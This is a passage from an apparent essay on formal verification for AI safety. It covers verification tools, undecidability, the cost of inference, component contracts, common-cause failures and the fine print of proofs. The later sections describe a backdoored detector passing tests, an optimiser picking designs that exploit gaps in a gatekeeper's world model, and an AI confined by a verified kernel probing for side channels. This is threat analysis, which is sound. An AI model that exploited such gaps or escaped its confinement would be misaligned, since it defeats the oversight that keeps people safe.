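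Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. One property was that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and it could ignore many of the ReLUs. These networks were easier to verify than the worst case, which is what NP-completeness describes.

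Verification tools have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 tools in July 2026. The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

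These figures make the tools look more powerful than they are. A typical problem was to check whether small changes to an image could change its label, and some of the problems for the largest network allowed changes to only one pixel. Nearly half of the problems were fairly easy, since a deliberately simple tool solved 1,551 of them. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. For this reason, the designers of one set of problems used shallow, narrow transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

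*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019, would still predict the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. At the main setting, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. With a smaller safety factor it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. Random tests and deliberate attacks found no errors with the larger factor. Because the factor was chosen using such tests, the certificates are good evidence but not proof.

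Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proofs about networks often treat their numbers as real numbers, although computers round them. In the usual double-precision format, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> comes out as 0, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get different results. To deal with this problem, the competition's organisers ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of standard software, though they acknowledge that borderline cases might come out differently elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he says that rounding makes such proofs irrelevant, because a verifier can allow for it. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it does so on ordinary processors.

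These difficulties matter little to GS AI when it checks a network's proposals without analyzing the network's internals. They affect anyone who wants to prove a theorem about the network itself, including the designers of a well-founded agent with neural components.

### Environments with many states

Checking a proposal requires working out what might happen in the world model, which can have an enormous number of states. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has 2<sup>100</sup> states, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

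The amount of computation needed for planning depends heavily on how the model is written. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* recounts a 1987 result about an agent that can always see which state it is in. If the model lists every state, a computer can determine whether a good enough policy exists in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length. But each added yes-or-no feature doubles that length. A description of 100 features may fit on one page, but no computer could store the full list of states.

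A proof can cover every state without examining each one. Suppose a data centre has 100 cooling pumps and must keep at least 60 running. All the pumps are on at the start, and the controller switches them off one at a time, only if more than 60 are running. The number of running pumps can therefore never fall below 60. Proving this requires checking only the starting state and the controller's rule, yet the proof covers every combination of pumps that can occur. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant. The energy of the weight on a spring is another example, and it covers infinitely many states.

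The difficulty of a proof therefore depends less on the number of states than on whether there is a short reason why the system is safe. If the pumps shared pipes, so that only certain combinations of them cooled the building, the engineer might have to check a great many cases. The proof about the 100 pumps also assumes that none of them breaks down.

### Questions that no algorithm can decide

Some problems cannot be solved by any program, even with unlimited time. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. For example, a program could check each even number above 2 in turn and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since the 18th century whether such a number exists, and a reliable test for halting would settle the question.

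Omohundro's reply to Dickson, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, also answers this objection. Turing's result means that no test can determine for every program whether it halts, but people can still write programs that they can prove things about. For example, an engineer who gives every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions knows that the program will halt.

According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Madani and colleagues proved a similar result about planning in 1999. They showed that even the simplest form of probabilistic planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always give the right answer. In this form, the agent cannot observe anything, so its plan is just a list of actions. The question is whether any list reaches the goal with a probability above some threshold. A computer can try one list after another and stop if it finds a good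 one. If there is none, it will search forever, because there are always longer lists to try.

The difficulty arises because the plan can be any length. With ten possible actions and at most 20 steps, there are about 10<sup>20</sup> plans. That is too many to try one by one, but the question is decidable.

Limits on the agent's memory can also help. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that requiring the memory to be finite is not enough, because it could still be of any size. Whether the agent can succeed with a given probability remains undecidable, and so does whether it can get arbitrarily close to certain success. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), the second question becomes NP-complete if the memory is small. This makes it decidable, though still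 as hard as verifying a ReLU network.

All these results are about whether a good plan exists. A verifier usually has an easier task, because it already has a particular agent to check. If the agent has a fixed, finite memory and the model has finitely many states, the verifier can find the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state by solving linear equations. Suppose that in each minute of an inspection, a drone has a 90% chance of continuing, a 9.99% chance of finishing safely and a 0.01% chance of crashing. The probability *x* that it crashes before it finishes satisfies

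*x* = 0.0001 + 0.9*x*,

so *x* is 0.001. This covers inspections of any length. A large model would need one equation for every state, so the verifier might run out of computing power, but the question is decidable.

A well-founded agent has to find its own plans, so the undecidability of planning affects it more directly. It can still choose the best plan it has found within a time limit, but it cannot always determine whether a better one exists.

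### Short proofs and systems designed to have them

Proofs are easier to check than to find, but the time needed to check one depends on its length, and some proofs may be impossibly long.

To prove that a ReLU network violates a property, someone only needs to provide an input that makes it do so, which anyone can check by running the network once. Proving that the network never violates the property requires ruling out every input. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some networks have properties that hold but have no proof of manageable length. A proof that goes through 10<sup>90</sup> cases is too long to check, even if the checker itself is only 300 lines long.

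For this reason, the competition treated the two kinds of claim differently. A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organisers checked. They accepted a report that a property held unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring the tools to output proofs is a longer-term goal. At present, users mostly have to trust large, complicated programs, whereas the proposals for AI assume a simple trusted checker.

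Here too, a designer can choose a system with a short proof, as the engineer did by setting a simple rule for the pumps. A gatekeeper can then reject anything without a proof, including safe programs whose proofs are too long or that nobody can find. Undecidability and long proofs make the system less useful, but they do not cause the gatekeeper to approve anything dangerous.

How much usefulness is lost depends on the task. For operating systems and access controls, seL4 suggests that people can build verified versions that work well enough. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, verifiable designs will be much worse than opaque ones at some tasks, and companies will be tempted to use the opaque ones.

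### What inference costs a well-founded agent

These critics do not discuss well-founded AI. However, Russell's use of probabilistic programs suggests that much of the computation needed for proof would instead be needed for inference, because the agent has to compute what its model implies.

Simulating a probabilistic program is often quick, while reasoning backwards from an observation can be extremely slow. Suppose a lock has 50 switches and a program sets each of them by tossing a coin. Another coin decides whether there is an intruder. An alarm sounds in two situations: there is an intruder and the switches happen to be in a position that opens the lock, or there is no intruder and all the switches are up. If *N* of the possible positions open the lock, then

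P(intruder | alarm) = *N* / (*N* + 1).

This probability is 0 if no position opens the lock and at least 50% if any does. The lock's wiring can represent any logical puzzle with 50 yes-or-no questions, so an agent that can calculate the probability can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The agent can also work out the number of solutions from the probability, so exact inference is at least as hard as counting them, which makes it #P-hard.

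If the agent could always estimate the probability to within 20 percentage points, it could distinguish 0% from 50%, which is enough to solve the puzzle. So approximation is also hard in the worst case.

These results date from the 1990s. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) credits Cooper (1990) with proving that exact inference is NP-hard and Roth (1996) with proving that approximate inference is too. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) credits Dagum and Luby with a proof about approximation.

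An agent also cannot rely as much as a verifier can on answers being easier to check than to find. A single position that opens the lock proves that *N* is at least 1, but proving that exactly 4,812 positions open it also requires showing that no others do.

### How the variables are connected

The worst case is a poor guide to how hard inference will be in a particular model. A hundred yes-or-no variables have 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> joint states, but inference can still be easy if few of the variables affect one another directly.

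Consider a machine that is either working or broken on each of 100 days, and suppose that its condition depends only on the day before. Let *a* be the probability that a working machine works the next day, and *b* the probability that a broken one does. Then

P(works tomorrow) = P(works today) × *a* + P(broken today) × *b*.

Calculating the probability that the machine is working the next day takes two multiplications and one addition, and so does calculating the probability that it is broken. Going from day 1 to day 100 takes 99 such steps, or 594 operations. If an inspector found the machine broken on day 60, a second pass in the other direction accounts for this and roughly doubles the work. The calculation never lists the joint states, because the two probabilities contain everything that matters about the past.

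Other patterns of connection require the algorithm to keep track of more variables at once.

| How 100 yes-or-no variables are connected | Combinations to track at once | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 2 | 600 |
| In a 10 × 10 grid, each with its neighbours | About 1,000 | A few hundred thousand |
| Each with all the others | About 10<sup>30</sup> | At least 10<sup>30</sup> |

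Treewidth is roughly the number of variables an algorithm has to consider together. A chain has a treewidth of 1, the grid 10 and the fully connected model 99. The running time of the best-known exact method grows exponentially with treewidth but only moderately with the number of variables.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed, under two assumptions that were unproven at the time, that no other feature of the pattern can make inference fast when the treewidth is high. For every family of patterns with growing treewidth, some probabilities make inference slow. Algorithms could still work well for the particular probabilities in a model, for example because most of the connections are weak.

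The calculation in Russell's login program that gave a 9% probability of shared ownership considered only two logins. A real website has many, and whether two of them share an owner can depend on the others. If login A has the same owner as B, and B has the same owner as C, then A and C also share an owner. The agent therefore has to consider how all the logins might be grouped by owner. Ten logins can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and 20 logins in about 52 trillion. An agent that went through the groupings one by one could not handle many more than 20 logins.

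Engineers can design models to make inference easy, just as they can design programs to be verifiable. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) describes how to learn models from data while limiting their treewidth. It cites evidence that the limit does not greatly reduce what the models can express about real data sets and may even improve predictions on new data. Finding the best model of this kind is NP-hard, except when the treewidth is 1.

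A designer who simplifies a model may leave out a connection that matters. A simplified login program could treat every pair of logins separately, which would be very fast, but it might then infer that A and B share an owner, that B and C do, and that A and C do not. Simplifying the model for speed may therefore cause the kind of misspecification that more data cannot correct.

### Conditional probabilities that no program can compute

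Inference can also be impossible. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proved that a computer can easily simulate some models whose conditional probabilities no program can compute, however long it runs.

The trouble arises with observations that can take a continuous range of values. For a yes-or-no observation, a conditional probability is one probability divided by another. But a sensor that could return any number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of returning a particular value, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

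In one construction by Ackerman and colleagues, a coin decides whether a program draws a fraction, such as 3/7, or a number that is not a fraction, such as the square root of ½. Anyone who knew the exact number would know how the coin landed, but a computer can read only finitely many digits, and after a million digits both types are still possible. In their main theorem, they build the halting times of all programs into a model, so a program that could compute the model's conditional probabilities would solve the halting problem.

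They also explain why statisticians rarely meet such cases. Conditioning is computable for discrete observations, such as recommendations between logins. It is also computable when measurements contain independent random errors whose distribution is computable and sufficiently smooth. A drone's distance sensor would normally meet this condition, if the programmer includes the error in the model. The theorem rules out an inference program that works for every model anyone could write. A well-founded agent only needs one that works for its own model, although that program may still take far too long to run.

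Some probabilistic programs also may never stop. For example, a program might start a counter at 1 and move it up or down by 1 at random until it reaches 0. If the counter goes up with probability 50%, it eventually reaches 0 with probability 1, but if it goes up with probability 51%, it has only about a 96% chance of ever reaching 0.

Deciding whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1 is, in general, harder than deciding whether an ordinary program halts. If someone runs an ordinary program and it halts, the question is settled. With a probabilistic program, even following every possible sequence of choices for a million steps might show only that it halts with a probability of at least 95%. An agent that reasons by generating imaginary worlds will get stuck if it waits for a run that never ends. If it abandons long runs, it will favour worlds that are quick to generate, which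 may not be the most probable ones. Russell's login program avoids the problem because it creates a finite number of people and logins and then stops.

### What approximation does to a guarantee

Exact inference is often too slow, so most well-founded agents would have to estimate probabilities, which weakens the theorems engineers can prove about them. With exact inference, the website in the login example can never suspend a pair of logins with a 9% probability of shared ownership, because its threshold is 50%. Suppose it instead generates ten random worlds that fit the evidence and suspends the pair if the logins share an owner in more than half of them. It would then wrongly suspend about one in 12,000 pairs at 9%, or about 80 in a million.

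The engineer can restore most of the guarantee by using more samples and a safety margin. If the agent generates 1,000 independent worlds and suspends a pair only if the estimate exceeds 60%, a standard statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality applies. For a pair whose true probability under the model is at most 50%, the chance of suspension is at most

exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.1²) = e<sup>−20</sup>,

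which is less than 1 in 400 million. The theorem is now about probabilities instead of certainties, but it is still strong enough for most purposes.

It requires independent samples that fit the evidence, which can be very hard to obtain. If the agent generates worlds at random and discards those that disagree with the evidence, it keeps about one world in 91 after a single recommendation in the login example. After recommendations in ten separate pairs, it keeps about one in 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

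Practical systems therefore often use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts with one world that fits the evidence and repeatedly makes small random changes, chosen so that it eventually visits each world in proportion to its probability. The sampling method that Arora and colleagues developed for open-universe models is of this type. Its weakness is that this can take a very long time. Suppose the evidence about 20 logins fits well with either one fraudster owning them all or 20 strangers owning one each. If the method changes the owner of one login at a time, it can get from one explanation to the other only through mixtures that fit the evidence badly. It may stay near the first explanation it finds for millions of steps. All its samples will then support that explanation, so the agent will appear certain, and nothing in the samples will indicate that it has missed the other one.

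Dalrymple and colleagues take this distinction into account when they rank verifiers. Probabilistic inference that is only known to converge in the limit is at level 6. Level 8, where they believe strong guarantees begin, requires a known bound on how much remains unchecked after a finite time. They accept that exact Bayesian reasoning over theories of the world is typically intractable and hope that neural networks and sampling can approximate it well enough. On their scale, a well-founded agent that relied on such approximations without a known bound would not have a strong guarantee, even if its model were perfect.

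The probability of a rare disaster is especially hard to estimate by simulation. Suppose an engineer has proved that a drone never flies when it estimates the risk of a crash at more than 1 in 10,000. The drone's model implies a risk of 1 in 1,000 for the next flight, but the drone estimates the risk by simulating 1,000 flights. There is a 37% chance that none of them ends in a crash, in which case the drone estimates the risk as zero and takes off without breaking the rule. To be 95% confident that the risk was below the limit, it would need about 30,000 simulated flights without a crash, or about 3 million if the limit were 1 in a million.

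A GS AI system with a probabilistic world model faces the same problem, because its verifier also has to calculate the probability of harm. The main difference is when it does so. A verifier that certifies a controller before deployment can run for weeks and withhold the certificate if it does not finish. A gatekeeper that checks individual actions has much less time, and so does a well-founded agent, which has to draw new inferences whenever it receives new evidence.

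## Whether understood parts make an understood system

Engineers seldom verify a large system in one piece, because the number of joint states grows too fast. Three components with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states, but an engineer who can check each component separately has to check only 3,000. Well-founded AI depends on this kind of division. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that people should be able to analyse the whole structure of an AI system as they analyse a nuclear power plant or an aeroplane. That requires a way to infer the properties of the whole from what is known about the parts.

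### Chaining guarantees

The usual method gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees about its output if its input meets some assumption. Two components fit together if the first's guarantee implies the second's assumption. For example, a drone might fly towards a wall at no more than 2 metres per second and measure its distance from the wall every tenth of a second.

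| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rangefinder | The air is clear | Each reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance |
| Planner | Each reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance | It orders a stop at least 1.5 m from the wall |
| Brakes | The order comes at a speed of at most 2 m/s | The drone stops within 1 m |

The planner orders a stop at the first reading below 1.8 metres. The previous reading was at least 1.8 metres, so the drone was at least 1.7 metres from the wall at that point, and it has flown at most 0.2 metres since. Together, the three contracts imply that in clear air the drone stops at least half a metre from the wall. An engineer who replaces the rangefinder has to prove only the new rangefinder's contract.

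No component guarantees clear air. Chaining passes each assumption back to an earlier component until only assumptions about the surroundings remain. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that identifying these assumptions is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering a system. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend choosing assumptions that the system can monitor while it runs. The drone could carry a fog sensor, for example, but the sensor would need a contract too.

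Contracts can also include probabilities. If each of the three contracts fails on at most one flight in 1,000, then at most three flights in 1,000 involve any failure, whether or not the failures are related. This rule cannot show that the whole system is more reliable than its least reliable part. To guarantee that the system fails on at most one flight in a million, every part would have to fail less often than that or have a backup.

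Seshia, who works with Russell on well-founded AI, was cautious about extending contracts to AI. He and his colleagues noted that designers of circuits and embedded systems had theories of compositional design, but that none yet existed for AI-based systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was more hopeful about agents with separate modules for prediction, goals and learning, but acknowledged that researchers lacked the formal "algebra" to define and compare such designs. Russell's fellowship project aims to supply something of the kind. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes it as combining probabilistic programming and formal verification with "a rigorous theory of component-based intelligent agent design". The project therefore has to work out the theory that would let engineers derive the properties of a whole agent from those of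 its parts.

### Failures with a common cause

When no single part is reliable enough, designers add a backup. If two sensors each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 trials and their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give this calculation for cars that detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and they state that it requires the failures to be independent.

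Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause, such as fog, that makes both sensors fail. If *p* is the failure rate of each sensor and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The sensors fail together about once in 10,000 trials, a hundred times the rate given by the simple multiplication. A third sensor hardly helps if the same cause affects it too.

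| Number of sensors | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, but a much smaller share would also matter. If one failure in 1,000 had a common cause, the two sensors would fail together twice as often as two independent sensors would.

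Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but they call the multiplication naive. They see no feasible way to confirm that failures are independent and no strong reason to believe they are, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They cite an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise self-driving car and was dragged several yards. They doubt that any training set would have included such a case. If none did, two perception systems trained on different data would both be unprepared for it.

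Testing alone cannot show that a system meets a very low required failure rate. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about a billion flight hours, which is 115,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously and more than a century for a thousand.

Regulators can certify aircraft because they do not rely on testing alone. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers already have good reason to believe the system contains no dangerous faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. They warn that this calculation may not apply to systems with learned components. The calculation supports Russell's comparison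 with aeroplanes, since each hour of testing would be stronger evidence of safety for an AI system that engineers really understood.

A well-founded agent can also represent common causes. If its program includes fog as a cause of failure in both sensors, then detecting that one has failed raises the probability that the other has failed from 0.1% to about 10%, and the drone can slow down. An agent that assumes the sensors fail independently will keep relying on the second one. As with the careful fraudster, though, someone has to think of including fog in the program.

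### Neural networks inside a semantic system

Before an agent can reason about a street or an instruction, it has to translate camera images and sentences into the terms of its model. Neural networks are the obvious choice for this, but they bring back some of the opacity that well-founded AI is meant to avoid.

They also break the chain of contracts. If nobody can specify what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, the planner has no guarantee to rely on. Seshia and colleagues, like Dalrymple and colleagues, would specify the behaviour of the whole car instead. This may make the car easier to verify, but it gives up on deriving the car's behaviour from that of its parts, which is the main promise of well-founded AI. Existing proofs about networks do not provide that guarantee, because they mostly show that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, which can be true even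 when the label is wrong.

How much an opaque network matters depends on what it is used for. In AlphaGo, a network that chose poor branches to explore would waste time or miss a good move, but it could not change the rules of Go. A perception network, by contrast, supplies the premises for all later reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can guarantee that deduction is valid, but that its conclusions are no better than its premises. They therefore think that neurosymbolic AI, which combines explicit reasoning with machine learning, still has the assurance problems of both.

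Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case in which the sensors detected a person but the system failed to respond properly. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. Lidar then classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, then alternated between the two, and finally classified her as a bicycle, except for a moment when it classified her as unknown. The software switched priority between sensors, so the car never determined where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way of combining sensors. Better methods have replaced it, but according to them, nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

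An explicit model might have helped here. A probabilistic program can represent one object of uncertain type and track its movement while the type remains undecided. Bloomfield and Rushby favour something similar, a single world model that predicts sensor readings and uses Bayesian inference to reduce its prediction errors.

Defenders of well-founded AI can also argue that a small network with one narrow job is easier to test than a large one that does everything. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would give a tester 95% confidence that a detector makes fewer than one error in 1,000, and the planner can then take that error rate into account. But if the planner simply accepts the detector's labels, searching through many options can make an accident likely even when errors are rare. For example, a drone might have to land in a crowd and consider 1,000 spots, all of them occupied. If its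 detector misses a person once in 1,000 times, independently for each spot, there is a 63% chance that at least one spot looks empty and the planner chooses to land on someone.

A well-founded agent can avoid the mistake. If it knows that only about one spot in 10,000 is really empty, Bayes' rule gives

P(occupied | looks empty) = (0.001 × 0.9999) / (0.001 × 0.9999 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.91,

so it does not land. Seshia and colleagues ask for exactly this, that designers carry a learned component's uncertainty through to the rest of the system's model.

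The calculation works only if the measured error rate applies where the drone is flying. It may not apply at night, and it does not apply when an attacker chooses the input. In his Senate testimony, Russell cites research showing that a company training a network for a customer can insert an undetectable backdoor, so that a specially prepared input produces any output the company wants. A detector with such a backdoor could pass all 3,000 tests. If the customer bought two detectors from the same company, both could have the same backdoor.

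Translating ordinary language into formal rules presents a similar difficulty. Suppose an owner tells a robot to let nobody into the laboratory after six, and a network translates this into a formal rule. If the network takes "six" to mean six in the morning, the robot will reason correctly from the wrong rule and turn people away all day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error. This would expose a translator that left out a condition. But a network that consistently confused morning and evening would make the same mistake in both directions, so it would translate the wrong rule back into "after six" and the owner would not notice the error.

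### Whether symbols mean what their names say

A programmer could replace "honest" with "G17" throughout Russell's login program, and the computer would perform the same calculations. The name only helps people who read the program. The variable's meaning depends on how the program uses it and on the data that affect it. In Russell's program, anyone who owns more than one login is dishonest, including the woman with a second account for her shop, although nobody who knew her would call her dishonest.

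Learning can make the name more misleading. Suppose the program learns from data how often the logins of a dishonest owner recommend each other, and that of the 1,000 people with several logins, 900 are shopkeepers and 100 are fraudsters. Fraudsters' logins recommend each other after 99% of transactions and shopkeepers' logins after 5%. If all these people's logins trade equally often, the program will learn a rate of about 14%. That figure is right on average for people with several logins, but an inspector who read it as the rate for dishonest owners would greatly underestimate how often fraudsters recommend their own accounts.

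A variable called "human" matches its name less closely, because its value usually depends on a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby note that perception systems need so much training data that another AI system often supplies the labels. The meaning of "human" would then depend on what the labelling system recognised as human. An engineer might prove that a car never drives towards anything its model classifies as human. The Uber car's sensors classified the victim as a vehicle, "other", unknown or a bicycle, so the theorem could have been true of that car without protecting her.

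A named variable is still less obscure than a weight in a network, because people know from its name what to test. They can show the detector thousands of pictures of people, including people with bicycles, and count how often the variable is true. If it is often false, they know which component to repair. An unlabelled part of a network offers no such starting point, although researchers have begun to associate some groups of artificial neurons with recognisable concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby think this work is still some way from providing the understanding that assurance requires.

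The size of the model is another obstacle. A general-purpose agent might need millions of learned rules, and AI systems might write many of them. Someone who spent one minute on each of a million rules would need about eight years of full-time work, so a team could read them all. But the rules also affect one another, and a million rules form about 500 billion pairs. Checking each pair for one second would take nearly 16,000 years of nonstop work.

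This problem contributed to the decline of expert systems, the rule-based programs popular in the 1980s. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together and so produce faulty output. Probabilistic programs avoid outright inconsistency because each completed run produces one possible world and the whole program defines one probability distribution. But they can still be incomplete, and rules that are plausible individually can together imply something absurd.

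Defenders reply that nobody has to read the whole program to understand a single decision. If the website wrongly suspends the shopkeeper, an engineer can find the few statements that led to the suspension, see that the program treats anyone with two logins as dishonest, and correct the definition. In a description of MIT's probabilistic programming software, Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) claims that such programs can report what they know, what they don't know and why, and that people can design, debug and test them in modules. It also claims that the software has outperformed machine learning in several applications. Good performance is evidence that the approach can work, but it does not show that people can understand an agent with millions of rules.

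Such local inspection helps with errors that people already suspect, but nobody knows which of the 500 billion pairs will cause the next mistake. A correction can also change conclusions elsewhere in the program, including some that were right. A new definition of dishonesty, for example, would alter every conclusion that depends on it. The engineer would have to repeat the tests, though the program's structure would show which conclusions might change.

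### How far GS AI avoids these problems

GS AI does not require anyone to understand the AI itself, so only its world model and checker depend on the argument that understood parts make an understood system.

That is still a demanding requirement for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building detailed models out of simpler ones, as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. They would also allow different standards within one system, such as a rigorous model of the sensors and a weaker one of social behaviour. A guarantee that depends on both models could then be no stronger than the weaker model allows.

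The checker can be short and contain no neural network, but a proof that an action is safe has to start from a description of the current state of the world. If that description comes from a learned perception system, GS AI has the same difficulty as well-founded AI. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of safety systems for self-driving cars that check the planned route against the car's own world model. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, she won't be in the model and the check won't protect her.

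A GS AI designer can reduce the risk by giving the gatekeeper separate sensors and a separately built model. The benefit depends on β, the share of failures that the two models have in common. If a well-founded agent uses one model both to choose actions and to judge their risks, β is 1 for errors in that model, so the agent's own judgement of risk adds no protection against them. Russell's definition also allows a designer to add an independent guard to a well-founded agent.

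Bloomfield and Rushby most trust guards that need no AI. If an unmanned aircraft is safe while it stays within a certain block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to allow such a guard, for example by running an automated shuttle bus on rails instead of in traffic. Simple guards miss a great deal in traffic. The American Automobile Association found automatic emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

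GS AI also faces the problem of the 1,000 landing spots when the gatekeeper has to recognise people. An opaque network can keep proposing spots until the gatekeeper's detector misses someone, and it will need fewer than 1,000 attempts if it has learned what the detector tends to miss. The gatekeeper can allow for the number of proposals, as the well-founded agent allowed for the crowd, but it has no measured error rate for spots that a network has chosen because they look empty.

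## What a valid proof leaves unproved about a deployed system

If a gatekeeper's detector misses a person, the gatekeeper can approve a landing on her even though its safety proof is valid. Critics fear that people will take "proved safe" to mean that nothing can go wrong, and so trust such systems too much. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) compares the assumptions of a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy, which may leave a customer who did not read it without cover.

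One example is seL4, the verified operating-system core. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", yet the second result in a search for the seL4 proofs was a page explaining why they don't guarantee this. Experts usually call a system secure if it withstands attackers with certain stated abilities, while many other people think "secure" means that it withstands every possible attack. Even experts find the theorems hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

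The dispute is much older than AI safety. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published a paper attacking the idea of proving programs correct. Omohundro blames the paper for setting computer science back by decades.

### How the assumptions limit the guarantee

Suppose a proof shows that harm has a probability of at most *e* if its assumptions hold, and that the assumptions fail with probability *d*. The total risk is

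P(harm) = P(harm | they hold) × P(they hold) + P(harm | they fail) × P(they fail).

The first product is at most *e*, since P(they hold) cannot exceed 1. The second is at most *d*, since harm cannot be more than certain when the assumptions fail. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ *e* + *d*.

If *e* is one in a million and *d* is one in a hundred, the bound is 1.0001%. A perfect proof, with *e* equal to zero, would lower it only to 1%. Halving *d* would lower it to about 0.5%, so once *e* is small, engineers gain far more by checking the assumptions than by improving the proof. Similarly, by Dickson's figures for Mars missions, flawless software would still leave about a 40% chance of losing the mission.

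The proof may still be very valuable. If the system without it would cause harm 20% of the time even when the proof's assumptions hold, the proof lowers the bound on the chance of harm from about 21% to about 1%.

The real risk may also be well below the bound. If only one failed assumption in ten leads to harm, the risk in the example is about 0.1%. But the proof cannot show this, because it applies only when all its assumptions hold. For instance, seL4's proof that programs cannot leak information to each other assumes that the kernel's mechanism for passing on device interrupts is switched off. Someone who needs interrupts and cares only about keeping the programs' memory separate can reasonably expect most of the protection to survive, but no theorem guarantees it. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that a large proof loses all its value when one assumption fails, but they know of no way to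 measure how much is left.

They also doubt that anyone can estimate *d* reliably without a lot of data. More assumptions make *d* larger. If a proof has seven assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, *d* may be as high as 0.7%.

### Why a capable optimiser makes this worse

The value of *d* depends on who chooses the cases. Suppose an AI designs batteries, and a gatekeeper approves those that its world model predicts will stay cool. The AI finds 10,000 designs that pass. For 100 of them, the model omits a source of heat that will make the battery catch fire. An engineer who picked a design at random would have a 1% chance of choosing a dangerous one.

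The AI submits the most powerful design that passes, not a random one. If heat limits power, the designs whose heat the model underestimates can be more powerful than any safe design, so the AI will probably submit one of the dangerous 100. For the designs that people build, *d* is then close to 100%. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to cause fires and doesn't know that the model is wrong.

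An adversary may look for mistakes in a proof's model of the system, as computer attackers already do. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, a program accesses some cells so often that neighbouring cells change too. The Spectre attack exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Running them early leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that a simple model of the program would not include. Both attacks can defeat a system even though the proof about its model remains valid.

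The developers of seL4 warned in the paper on their information-flow proof that the proof might miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, their colleague Anna Lyons found one. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one program could have used that state to signal to another. Murray and van Oorschot explain that the proof's model left this state out because the kernel never used it. An AI confined by such a kernel could search for similar gaps for as long as it ran.

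### What happened to verified software

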